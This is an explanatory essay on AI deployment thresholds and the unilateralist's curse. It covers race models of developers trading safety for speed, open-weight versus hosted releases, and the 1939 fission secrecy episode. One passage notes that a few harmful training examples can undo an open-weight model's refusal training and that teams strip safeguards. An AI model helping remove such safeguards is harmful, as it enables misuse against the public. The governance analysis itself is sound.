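# How the least cautious AI developer sets the effective deployment threshold

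## Deployment thresholds and when the lowest one decides

A deployment threshold is the level of risk, or of evidence about safety, at which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer is willing to release a system. Every developer that releases systems has a threshold, even if it is unwritten, and thresholds differ between developers. When several developers can build systems with about equally strong versions of the same dangerous capability, the most permissive developer may determine whether that capability is released at all.

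Anthropic, a leading developer that makes the Claude models, raises this worry in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It concludes that if one developer paused to build protections while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic is an interested party, since the argument also gives a developer a reason to keep going. Whether the argument holds depends on the kind of release and the kind of harm.

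### Releases and thresholds

Most people use AI models in hosted form, sending requests through a website, an app or a programming interface to a model on servers that its developer controls. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that this lets the developer monitor how people use the model, update the filters around it, cut off a customer or shut the model down. By contrast, anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour. They can then run the model privately, modify it and pass on copies, usually without the developer knowing.

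The difference between hosted and open-weight models matters most for safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. A hosted model can have several layers of safeguards, such as identity checks, filters on questions and answers, and monitoring. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that an open-weight model is released with little more than its training to refuse certain requests, and that a small number of harmful training examples can undo that training. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They also point out that a company can release a hosted model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public.

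A developer can also release a model in steps and set a threshold for each one. With GLM-5.3, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then the developer widened hosted access, and it released the weights last. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold for releasing weights should be stricter, because an ability that is tolerable behind a monitored interface may be too dangerous in a downloadable file.

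*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the standard safety engineering procedure for deciding whether to release a product. The developer estimates the risk and compares it with criteria it chose beforehand. If the risk is too high, the developer adds protections and estimates again; if the risk is acceptable, it can release the product. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. When a model crosses some of Meta's thresholds, the company decides not to release it, while Anthropic and OpenAI require specified safety and security measures when a model crosses theirs. Companies usually make the final decision themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible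 Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough.

Deployment thresholds can also differ in how much uncertainty about danger a developer accepts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because its tests had not ruled out that the model had reached a dangerous level of knowledge about weapons, though they had not shown that it had. A developer that waited for proof of danger would have released the same model with fewer protections.

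Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the published safety policies of twelve companies and found none that expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that releasing rough policies early and revising them is perhaps the best hope of reducing risk at a satisfactory pace. But thresholds without numbers are hard to compare across companies. The percentages in the example below are a simplification, and no company's policy supplies them.

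### Four developers and one system

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, have each built a system that could help a malicious user cause a serious harm. Developer A will tolerate up to a 0.1 percent chance of that harm, B 0.5 percent, C 1 percent and D 5 percent. All four look at the same evidence and agree that releasing such a system carries a 3 percent chance. A, B and C don't release theirs, but D does because 3 percent is below its threshold, and the capability becomes available.

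D has the highest risk tolerance of the four, and so the lowest threshold for deployment. The group's average tolerance is 1.65 percent and its median is 0.75 percent. Either limit would have kept the system back, but neither affects the outcome. The system would still be released if A, B and C all cut their tolerance to 0.01 percent, but not if D alone cut its tolerance from 5 percent to 2 percent.

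The effective threshold is the bar that in practice decides whether a capability becomes available, whoever releases it. The claim is that if any one release is enough to cause the harm, the effective threshold is the lowest bar among the developers who have a comparable system. If *t* is the risk that a developer tolerates and *r* is the risk that they all see in the release, the system comes out as soon as *r* is no greater than the largest *t* among the developers able to release it.

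That last phrase matters if, for example, D is a year behind the others. For that year the effective threshold is C's 1 percent, and a system with a 3 percent risk is not deployed. When D catches up, the effective threshold rises to 5 percent, although no developer has changed its own threshold. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models were six months to a year behind the best closed ones.

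### Where the claim holds

The example rests on four conditions, and each can fail.

D must have a comparable system, meaning one that can do the task relevant to a given risk about as well as the system the others are withholding. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) defines a substitute in this way, by one specified capability, so a model might replace another for finding weaknesses in software and still be useless for breaking into a network on its own. A developer well behind on general tests can therefore match the others on the capability relevant to the risk. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it compared the model with its best closed one on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. By Zhang's account, the open model scored only 1.2 percentage points lower, and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot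 did about as well.

One release must also be enough to make the harm possible. With open weights it often is, because users can divide the labour. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered model, which people without that skill can then download and run. They add that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and modify that the danger lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Some harms also require more than a model. If the scarce ingredient is a laboratory, D's release adds less risk than the example suggests.

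The lowest threshold decides permanently only if nobody can withdraw the release. If D only hosts its system, D can withdraw it when trouble appears, and the low threshold decides for a few weeks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) says closed developers have this power "in theory", and the qualifier is fair because D has to notice the misuse and want to stop it. By then a rival may have distilled the model, using its answers to train a copy.

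Finally, the lowest threshold decides only if no outsider can veto deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not each manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A manufacturer willing to accept more accidents cannot act on that preference. An equivalent authority for AI would need power over every developer with a comparable system. If it had power over A, B and C but not D, the effective threshold would stay at 5 percent.

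A single release is not enough to cause many ordinary harms in full, because they grow with each developer's own customers. Suppose each of the four developers has ten million users, and the models of A, B and C give dangerously misleading medical advice to one user in 100,000, while D's model does so to one in 1,000. The total is 10,300 people misled, of whom 10,000 are D's customers. If A, B and C had been as careless as D, the total would have been 40,000. Their caution spared 29,700 people, and D could cancel that benefit only by winning over their customers. For harms of this sort, the developers' average level of caution matters, weighted by how many people use each model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives an example of a measure that works this way, a chatbot that directs users to accurate sources during an election. This helps the chatbot's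 users whatever competing developers do.

Misuse falls between these cases. Commey separates sophisticated adversaries, who can steal, copy or buy a substitute, from opportunistic ones, who use whatever is easy to get. A's refusal to release its model may not stop a foreign intelligence service, but it may stop a bored teenager, at least until D's version is equally easy to find. The lowest threshold can therefore determine access for one group of users before it does for another.

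### Three ways the lowest bar can prevail

Substitution is the most direct mechanism. Once D has released its model, a malicious user whom A turns away goes to D instead. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* describes this case, in which a single unrestricted release of an equally capable model undercuts the restrictions on all the others. A's threshold is unchanged but no longer matters for this harm. A may then reason that its own release would add little to the existing danger. This addition is usually called marginal risk, as opposed to the total risk of a system.

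Developers with the same risk tolerance can still make different release decisions when they estimate the risk differently. If all four developers accept a 1 percent risk but estimate the system's risk at 0.5, 2, 3 and 4 percent, the one with the 0.5 percent estimate releases it. When the estimates are honest guesses scattered around the true risk, the developer that releases is the most optimistic one, and quite possibly the most wrong. Philosophers analyzed this problem between 2012 and 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse.

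Competitive pressure changes developers' thresholds. A developer that fears losing customers or investors to a faster rival may shorten its safety tests, and large models cost so much to build that falling behind is dangerous for the company. Theorists have modelled such races since 2013. Company policies can spread the pressure between firms. Stelling and colleagues found several that measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across companies. Under this pressure, A, B and C may also release, at a risk they would have refused if they had been alone.

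A real release can involve all of these at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards why a careful developer gave way. The remedies differ, though: better shared evidence would narrow a disagreement about risk, but it wouldn't stop a developer that knows the risk is 3 percent and accepts it.

### The cost of a high bar

D is not necessarily wrong. The example fixes the chance of harm but leaves out the system's benefits, and a 3 percent chance of serious harm might be defensible for some systems but not others. Tse and colleagues list benefits that are lost when an open model is withheld: outside researchers can examine its workings, institutions can use it without sending sensitive data elsewhere, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it. Caution can even reduce safety. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to the same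 capability, and these may include the people who maintain and defend ordinary software. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, wrote that a developer that moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, while one that moves too slowly may leave someone less careful to cause it.

Letting the most cautious developer decide would create the opposite problem. If all four had to agree, the effective threshold would be A's 0.1 percent, and a very useful system with a 0.2 percent risk would not be deployed even though the other three would accept it. Economists have studied problems like that of the least cautious developer. Weitzman (2015) analysed geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, as a "free-driver" problem, because the technology may be so cheap that the country wanting the most cooling can set the temperature for all. Too little cooling and too much are both harmful,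 and in his model a supermajority vote gives the best outcome. Weitzman called the paper exploratory, and it depends on very strong assumptions. If three of the four developers had to agree, the threshold would be 0.5 percent. Whether that is better than 5 percent depends on the system's benefits, which the four tolerances don't measure.

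## 2012 to 2016: the unilateralist's curse

In the example of the four developers, everyone agreed that the release carried a 3 percent risk, and D went ahead because it tolerated more risk than the others. Philosophers at Oxford University studied a different case, in which the actors share a goal and disagree only about the facts. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a harmful action becomes more likely as more people are able to take it, even if all of them mean well and none is more careless than the rest. They called this the unilateralist's curse. A 2012 technical report from their Oxford institute had already used the name, and their 2013 working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas), had made most of the argument.

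"The Unilateralist's Curse" uses the introduction of rabbits to Australia as one of its historical examples. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly remarked that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and one landowner's misjudgment of the risk was enough to cause this even though everyone else had held back.

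### Why good intentions don't help

Suppose that several actors can each take some action, such as releasing an AI system, and that the action takes effect if even one of them acts. Its true value for the world is positive if it does more good than harm, and is the same whoever acts. No actor knows this value, so each relies on an estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent of one another and equally likely to be positive or negative. Each actor goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero.

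Now suppose the true value is −1, so that the release does harm, and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the harm about as large as a typical error in judging it. An actor wrongly goes ahead when its error is greater than 1, which happens 15.9 percent of the time, and holds back the other 84.1 percent. The chance that all five actors in a group hold back is 0.841 to the fifth power, or 42 percent, so at least one releases the system 58 percent of the time. With ten actors, the figure is 82 percent. In general, if *F* is the chance that a single actor holds back, the chance that at least one of *N* actors goes ahead is 1 − *F*^*N*. This approaches certainty as *N* grows, unless errors are limited in size so that none can be large enough to cause a release.

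The highest estimate determines the outcome, and the highest of several guesses tends to be too high, even though nobody in this group is selfish or biased towards release. Among five actors, the highest estimate averages +0.16, although the true value is −1. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value most, and so pays too much. As a group grows, its highest estimate moves further from the true value, even though its average estimate becomes more accurate.

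Beneficial actions don't have the same problem. If the true value is +1, the release fails to happen only if all five actors wrongly hold back, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000. Very harmful actions are also unlikely in this model, because few people mistake them for good ones. At a true value of −3, the chance that any of the five goes ahead is below 1 percent. The curse is therefore strongest when the harm is small compared with the uncertainty about it. That can be true even of a possible catastrophe if experts' estimates of it differ enormously. Armstrong (2016) argued in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that such estimates often will differ this much, because rare disasters leave little data and people fall back on models that disagree.

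More caution from each actor can cancel the effect. To reduce the group's chance of a wrong release to the 16 percent of a single actor, each of the five may err only 3.4 percent of the time. Each must then require an estimate above about 0.83 instead of above zero. With ten actors, the threshold is about 1.12. Bostrom and colleagues instead calculate the threshold that gives the best average result across good and bad actions. If true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do, that threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

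### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

These figures depend on the errors being independent, and Bostrom and colleagues concede in a footnote that real actors probably have overlapping information. Rival AI developers read much of the same research and run similar tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the five actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 58 to 41 percent. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 26 percent, and if the errors are identical it is 16 percent, because all five then make the same decision.

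Pooling evidence works much better, as long as the errors are independent. If the five actors average their estimates and act together on the result, they go wrong only 1.3 percent of the time. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pooled estimate is wrong 10 percent of the time. Overlapping information makes the curse milder, but it also reduces what developers can gain by pooling their estimates. If all five rely on a safety test that misses a danger, averaging their estimates will not reveal it.

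Bias is separate from the curse. If everyone is too optimistic, a harmful release is likely even with only one actor, and the curse makes it more likely. General pessimism could offset the curse, though Bostrom and colleagues think that may be rare.

### The remedies and what they demand of rivals

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias. The table compares several decision rules for five actors whose errors are independent.

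| How the five decide | A harmful release (value −1) goes ahead | A beneficial release (value +1) fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release, on an estimate above 0 | 58% | 0.01% |
| Anyone may release, on an estimate above 0.83 | 16% | 1.5% |
| One chosen actor decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All act on the average of their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Anyone may veto | 0.01% | 58% |

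Sharing data and reasoning gives the best balance in the table. Bostrom and colleagues call this collective deliberation, and they say it can fail because it takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and sharing the information is sometimes itself the dangerous act. People who have all the facts can also disagree. AI companies would face each of these problems. A developer would have to tell competitors what its unreleased model can do, which is a commercial secret, and it might not know which of them had a comparable system. Evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon may also be unsafe to share in detail.

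An actor can also correct its estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead, and in that case the others have presumably seen something that put them off. The actor should therefore judge the release as though its own estimate were the most favourable in the group. Sensible bidders lower their bids in auctions for the same reason.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works through a version of the curse in which each actor gets a favourable or unfavourable signal. Suppose there are five actors, each signal is right 75 percent of the time, and the action is initially as likely to be good as bad. One actor gets a favourable signal. If the other four would also act on a favourable signal, their inaction means they all got unfavourable ones, and the chance that the action is good is only 1 in 28. So the actor should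 hold back. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody acts regardless of their signal, so inaction no longer indicates which signals the others got.

In the essay's stable solution for fifteen actors, each follows a favourable signal only about 15 percent of the time, and a harmful action goes ahead about 43 percent of the time. If all fifteen always followed their signals, it would go ahead 99 percent of the time, so the curse is partly a result of naive reasoning. A majority vote does far better, with an error rate of about 2 percent.

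For a company, this remedy means cancelling a launch that its own staff think is safe, because competitors' silence might mean they judged it unsafe. The company needs to know roughly how many competitors could release the same thing, and its restraint achieves less if they don't reciprocate. If four of the five actors adopt the 0.83 bar and the fifth keeps its bar at zero, the chance of a wrong release is 27 percent, compared with 16 percent if all five adopt it. The higher bar also prevents beneficial releases more often than the table suggests when the benefit is small. At a true value of +0.2, the five would miss the benefit 21 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if they all kept their bars at zero.

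If neither discussion nor private reasoning is enough, people can keep their own opinions and let the group decide what they do. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the group's bias, although that person can still make mistakes. More practical options are following existing laws and customs or holding a majority vote. Where a vote is impossible, each actor can act only if it thinks most of the others would vote for it.

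In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers together. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. Individuals can also be persuaded to hold back. In 2019 a student who had rebuilt GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI was withholding, decided not to release his copy after hearing the arguments against it.

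A binding vote would require much more of rival companies, since the losers would have to shelve a finished product. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries able to cool the planet, four of which will accept a majority decision while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for excluding the fifth from the vote, but that wouldn't stop it from acting. National law doesn't always solve the problem either. If each developer defers to its own government, the government with the most favourable view of the release is the most likely to allow it, and the same problem arises between countries.

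It is also unclear who should vote. A vote limited to those able to act leaves out everyone else the action affects, as well as anyone who never developed the ability to act because they thought the project harmful. This is a serious flaw for AI, because a company that decided against building a dangerous system would have no say in whether others released theirs.

### When the keenest actor isn't mistaken

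Developer D in the earlier example judged the risk correctly and accepted it. Weitzman's "free-driver" model of geoengineering, first circulated as a working paper in 2012, fits this kind of disagreement better than the unilateralist's curse does.

Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might cost about eight billion dollars a year, an amount Weitzman treats as zero. If country *i* prefers the level of cooling *x*ᵢ, and countries can't undo each other's cooling, the outcome is max{*x*ᵢ}, the highest level that any country wants. Countries that prefer less get too much. If countries could easily reverse each other's cooling, there would be no settled outcome. The result therefore depends on irreversibility. Similarly, a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, but it can withdraw a model it hosts.

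If five countries of equal population want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of cooling, and each is free to act, the world gets 10. Weitzman suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, treating a unit of excess as three times as bad as a unit of shortfall. The countries' combined loss is then 102 at 10 units, compared with 15 at the best level, 1 unit, and 16 with no cooling at all.

A vote can find the best level if its rules match these weights. Raising the amount of cooling takes three quarters of the votes, and lowering it takes one quarter. Four of the five countries would vote to go from 0 to 1, which is enough, but only three would vote to go from 1 to 2, which is too few. The countries don't have to agree on the facts or change what they want. But the country that wants the most cooling must obey the vote, and Weitzman admits that there are very few precedents for binding international votes.

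### Objections

The unilateralist's curse assumes that actors share a goal and make honest mistakes, which are strong assumptions to make about companies. Bostrom and colleagues note that self-interested actors can also go wrong because what is good for them may be bad for everyone else, or because they may overestimate their own gain. The curse doesn't describe either case, and from 2013 onwards theorists built separate models of developers racing each other.

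Developers who honestly think a release is safe have little reason to want a limit on everyone, but developers who feel trapped by competition do. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown. Signing a petition is easy, and employees don't set company policy. Still, this is evidence that many people inside the companies see competition as the problem, and remedies for honest disagreement wouldn't be enough to solve it.

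Another objection is that conformity can protect a mistaken consensus. Much progress came from people who ignored the majority, and the authors admit in the 2013 working paper that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak.

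Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the rest. They also suggest that excessive deference to authority may once have suppressed independent action so strongly that the curse helped to offset it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the principle, argues that punishment of dissenters, loyalty to friends and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things still discourage independent action. This is a good reason not to apply the principle everywhere, but it is less persuasive for AI releases, because the company that releases first gains customers and prestige. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about modern science, in which honours go to whoever publishes first.

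Conformity can also help groups whose cooperation harms society. The working paper gives the example of mafia bosses, any one of whom could break up their cartel by leaving. If they learned to defer to each other, the cartel would last longer and society would be worse off. An agreement among a few AI companies about what to withhold would raise the suspicion that it served the companies at society's expense, particularly if it also kept prices high.

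The curse reverses when any one actor can block an action. The last row of the table shows that harmful releases then almost never happen, but five well-meaning actors block a beneficial one 58 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. A safety agreement that takes effect only if every developer signs would have the same weakness, because one developer that underestimated its value could block it.

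Armstrong accepts the theory but doubts that it matters in most of life, because institutions already catch individual mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since later trials exist to find such dangers. He expects the curse to matter for rare catastrophes, in poorly regulated fields and with new technologies, where those protections are missing. In 2016 he thought future AI, though not the AI of the time, would belong to all three groups. Early work on nuclear fission, from January 1939 to June 1940, shows what can happen before such protections exist.

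### The fission papers of 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. In January 1939, in New York, he learned that German scientists had split uranium. On 2 February he wrote to the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. As Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suggested that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if they found that fission released neutrons.

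*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened next, using letters, cables and interviews. Joliot-Curie's group didn't answer Szilard's letter. Two days after Szilard wrote, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Paris but didn't mention secrecy. In mid-March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia. Their teams sent papers to the journal *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller argued for keeping the results secret. Fermi disagreed, but by Szilard's account he said that this was a democracy and accepted the majority's wish. He asked the journal to delay publication. This was the kind of majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues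 later recommended, except that the physicists in Paris did not take part.

On 31 March Szilard's allies cabled Paris to ask whether the French would delay their papers too. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion. Around 5 April the French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington laboratory's results.

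Those results concerned a different source of neutrons, too weak to sustain a chain reaction, but a later news release had wrongly equated them with the French discovery. Szilard cabled an explanation, but Joliot-Curie answered, "my opinion is to publish now". On 7 April his group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. *Nature* published it on 22 April, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

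The unilateralist's curse explains part of the decision by Joliot-Curie's group to publish its chain-reaction research. The group believed that a bomb was many years away, if possible at all, and that nuclear power would come sooner. They were right about the bombs physicists then imagined, which were made of tons of natural uranium. But they also feared losing credit and research money to competitors, and they doubted that everyone would keep to a secrecy pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They also thought German and Soviet scientists already understood the importance of chain reactions, so secrecy would achieve little.

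The French group also thought that scientists everywhere were working on the question, but Weart found that only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. The group treated this supposed competition as a reason to publish quickly, although in the model of the curse, a large number of other actors is a reason for more caution.

It is unclear how much harm the publication did. Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that the publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Szilard's attempts at secrecy probably slowed the German project, but this may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind the Americans for unrelated reasons.

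Secrecy worked better in the spring of 1940, when Columbia withheld a measurement by Fermi and a colleague showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it could be used in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war.

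In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before publishing them. The committee held back the sensitive ones and circulated them to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised to publish them eventually with their original dates, so that the authors would still get credit for being first. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on the subject when the war began, and by then German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

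## 2013 onwards: models of developers racing each other

Joliot-Curie's group published its fission results partly because it feared losing credit and money to competitors. A similar fear can lead an AI developer to take a risk it would otherwise refuse, even when it has judged the risk correctly. Since 2013, theorists have modelled AI development as a race in which each developer can gain speed by giving up safety.

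Restraint by its rivals could stop such a developer, but better evidence won't, though it might stop one that had made an honest mistake. Competitive pressure can also cause misjudgement, since a company that badly wants to launch has a motive to believe its most favourable safety test.

### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It then chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

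A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

In an example with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.8, it wins 68 percent of the time and 80 percent of those wins are safe, so its payoff rises to 0.544. The rival's best reply is to cut to about 0.69, and the first team's best reply to that is 0.62. The cuts continue until both reach 0.5, where neither gains by changing its safety level. Without either team misjudging anything,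 the chance of disaster reaches 50 percent and each team's expected payoff falls to 0.25, half of what both would have had with full precautions.

In the general case, each team's safety level is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra danger matters to the team only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, so a team with many rivals loses less by being careless. Teams are more careful when enmity is lower, because losing is more bearable, and when *μ* is higher, because differences in skill matter more and skimping on precautions gains less.

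The table gives the chance of disaster that the model's formulas produce for some other cases.

| Teams | *μ* | *e* | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. When each team knows only its own, weak teams cut safety the most, because they have little other hope of winning. When everyone knows everything, the danger depends on how far the leader is ahead of the next team. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster, and in a near tie it takes almost no precautions. A leader that is at least *e* ahead can take full precautions.

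Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. A weak and careless team is then unlikely to beat many rivals. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

### Luck and knowledge of rivals

The finding that ignorance is safest is hard to apply to companies that publish test scores, and part of it depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced that assumption with a model in which luck also affects which of two states wins a race for a military technology. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)), where e is the mathematical constant and *m*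 measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time if *m* is 5, and 99 percent if *m* is 50.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to decide who wins. Information about rivals can reduce the danger if two states learn that they are far apart and compete less, or increase it if they learn that they are close and slash their precautions to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. They expect that to be likely when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and less likely when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works. Successive language models look more like iterations, although a new method can change who is ahead.

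A competitor can also keep racing after its rival has dropped out, because it doesn't know that the rival has stopped. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, and in 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter, because each state relies partly on the other's care and neglects its own. This matters for AI because a company that comes second usually releases its system anyway.

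### When a laggard gambles

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a close race is the most dangerous kind when everyone knows who is ahead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reached a different conclusion by letting developers learn over time how to make a technology safer. In their model, two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each has a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 it can deploy without danger. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1, losing gives −*e*, where *e* is less than 1, and winning gives 0.

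In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is far behind the leader does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up, because its primitive version would probably fail. A laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader also holds back unless it catches up, because defeat is bearable enough that it won't risk a shared disaster. A bitterly hostile laggard with a fairly capable technology is more dangerous. It may deploy something it barely understands because it expects to lose otherwise, and the leader may then deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, the danger falls because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

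Small safety improvements can increase the overall risk in this model. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if the chance of disaster from doing so is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, they do so only if the laggard catches up. An advance that lowered the risk from 18 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because the states would deploy sooner and more often. A larger improvement would still reduce it. The percentages depend on the chosen values, and Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium.

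### The most reckless competitor

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), by the Vanderbilt University economist Mattias Polborn, has the result closest to the claim that the least cautious developer sets the deployment threshold. In its model, several developers choose how loosely to restrict their AI. Looser restrictions make a stronger product, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Only the loosest developer's choice affects the chance of catastrophe, so a developer that is stricter than a rival becomes less competitive without making anyone safer, and it gains by relaxing its restrictions until it matches the rival.

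In equilibrium, all the developers choose the same level of safety, even if they value winning differently. Whether they can sustain a given level depends only on the developer that values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe. If that developer is D, and A, B and C become more afraid of a catastrophe while D does not, none of the four becomes safer.

Even a small prize can produce a large risk. Suppose two developers value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. The chance of catastrophe is 6.7 percent if the contest rewards a small advantage moderately (a setting of 3 in the model), and 42 percent if it rewards a small advantage very strongly (a setting of 30). These figures are for the least risky equilibria. There is always another equilibrium in which nobody accepts any restrictions.

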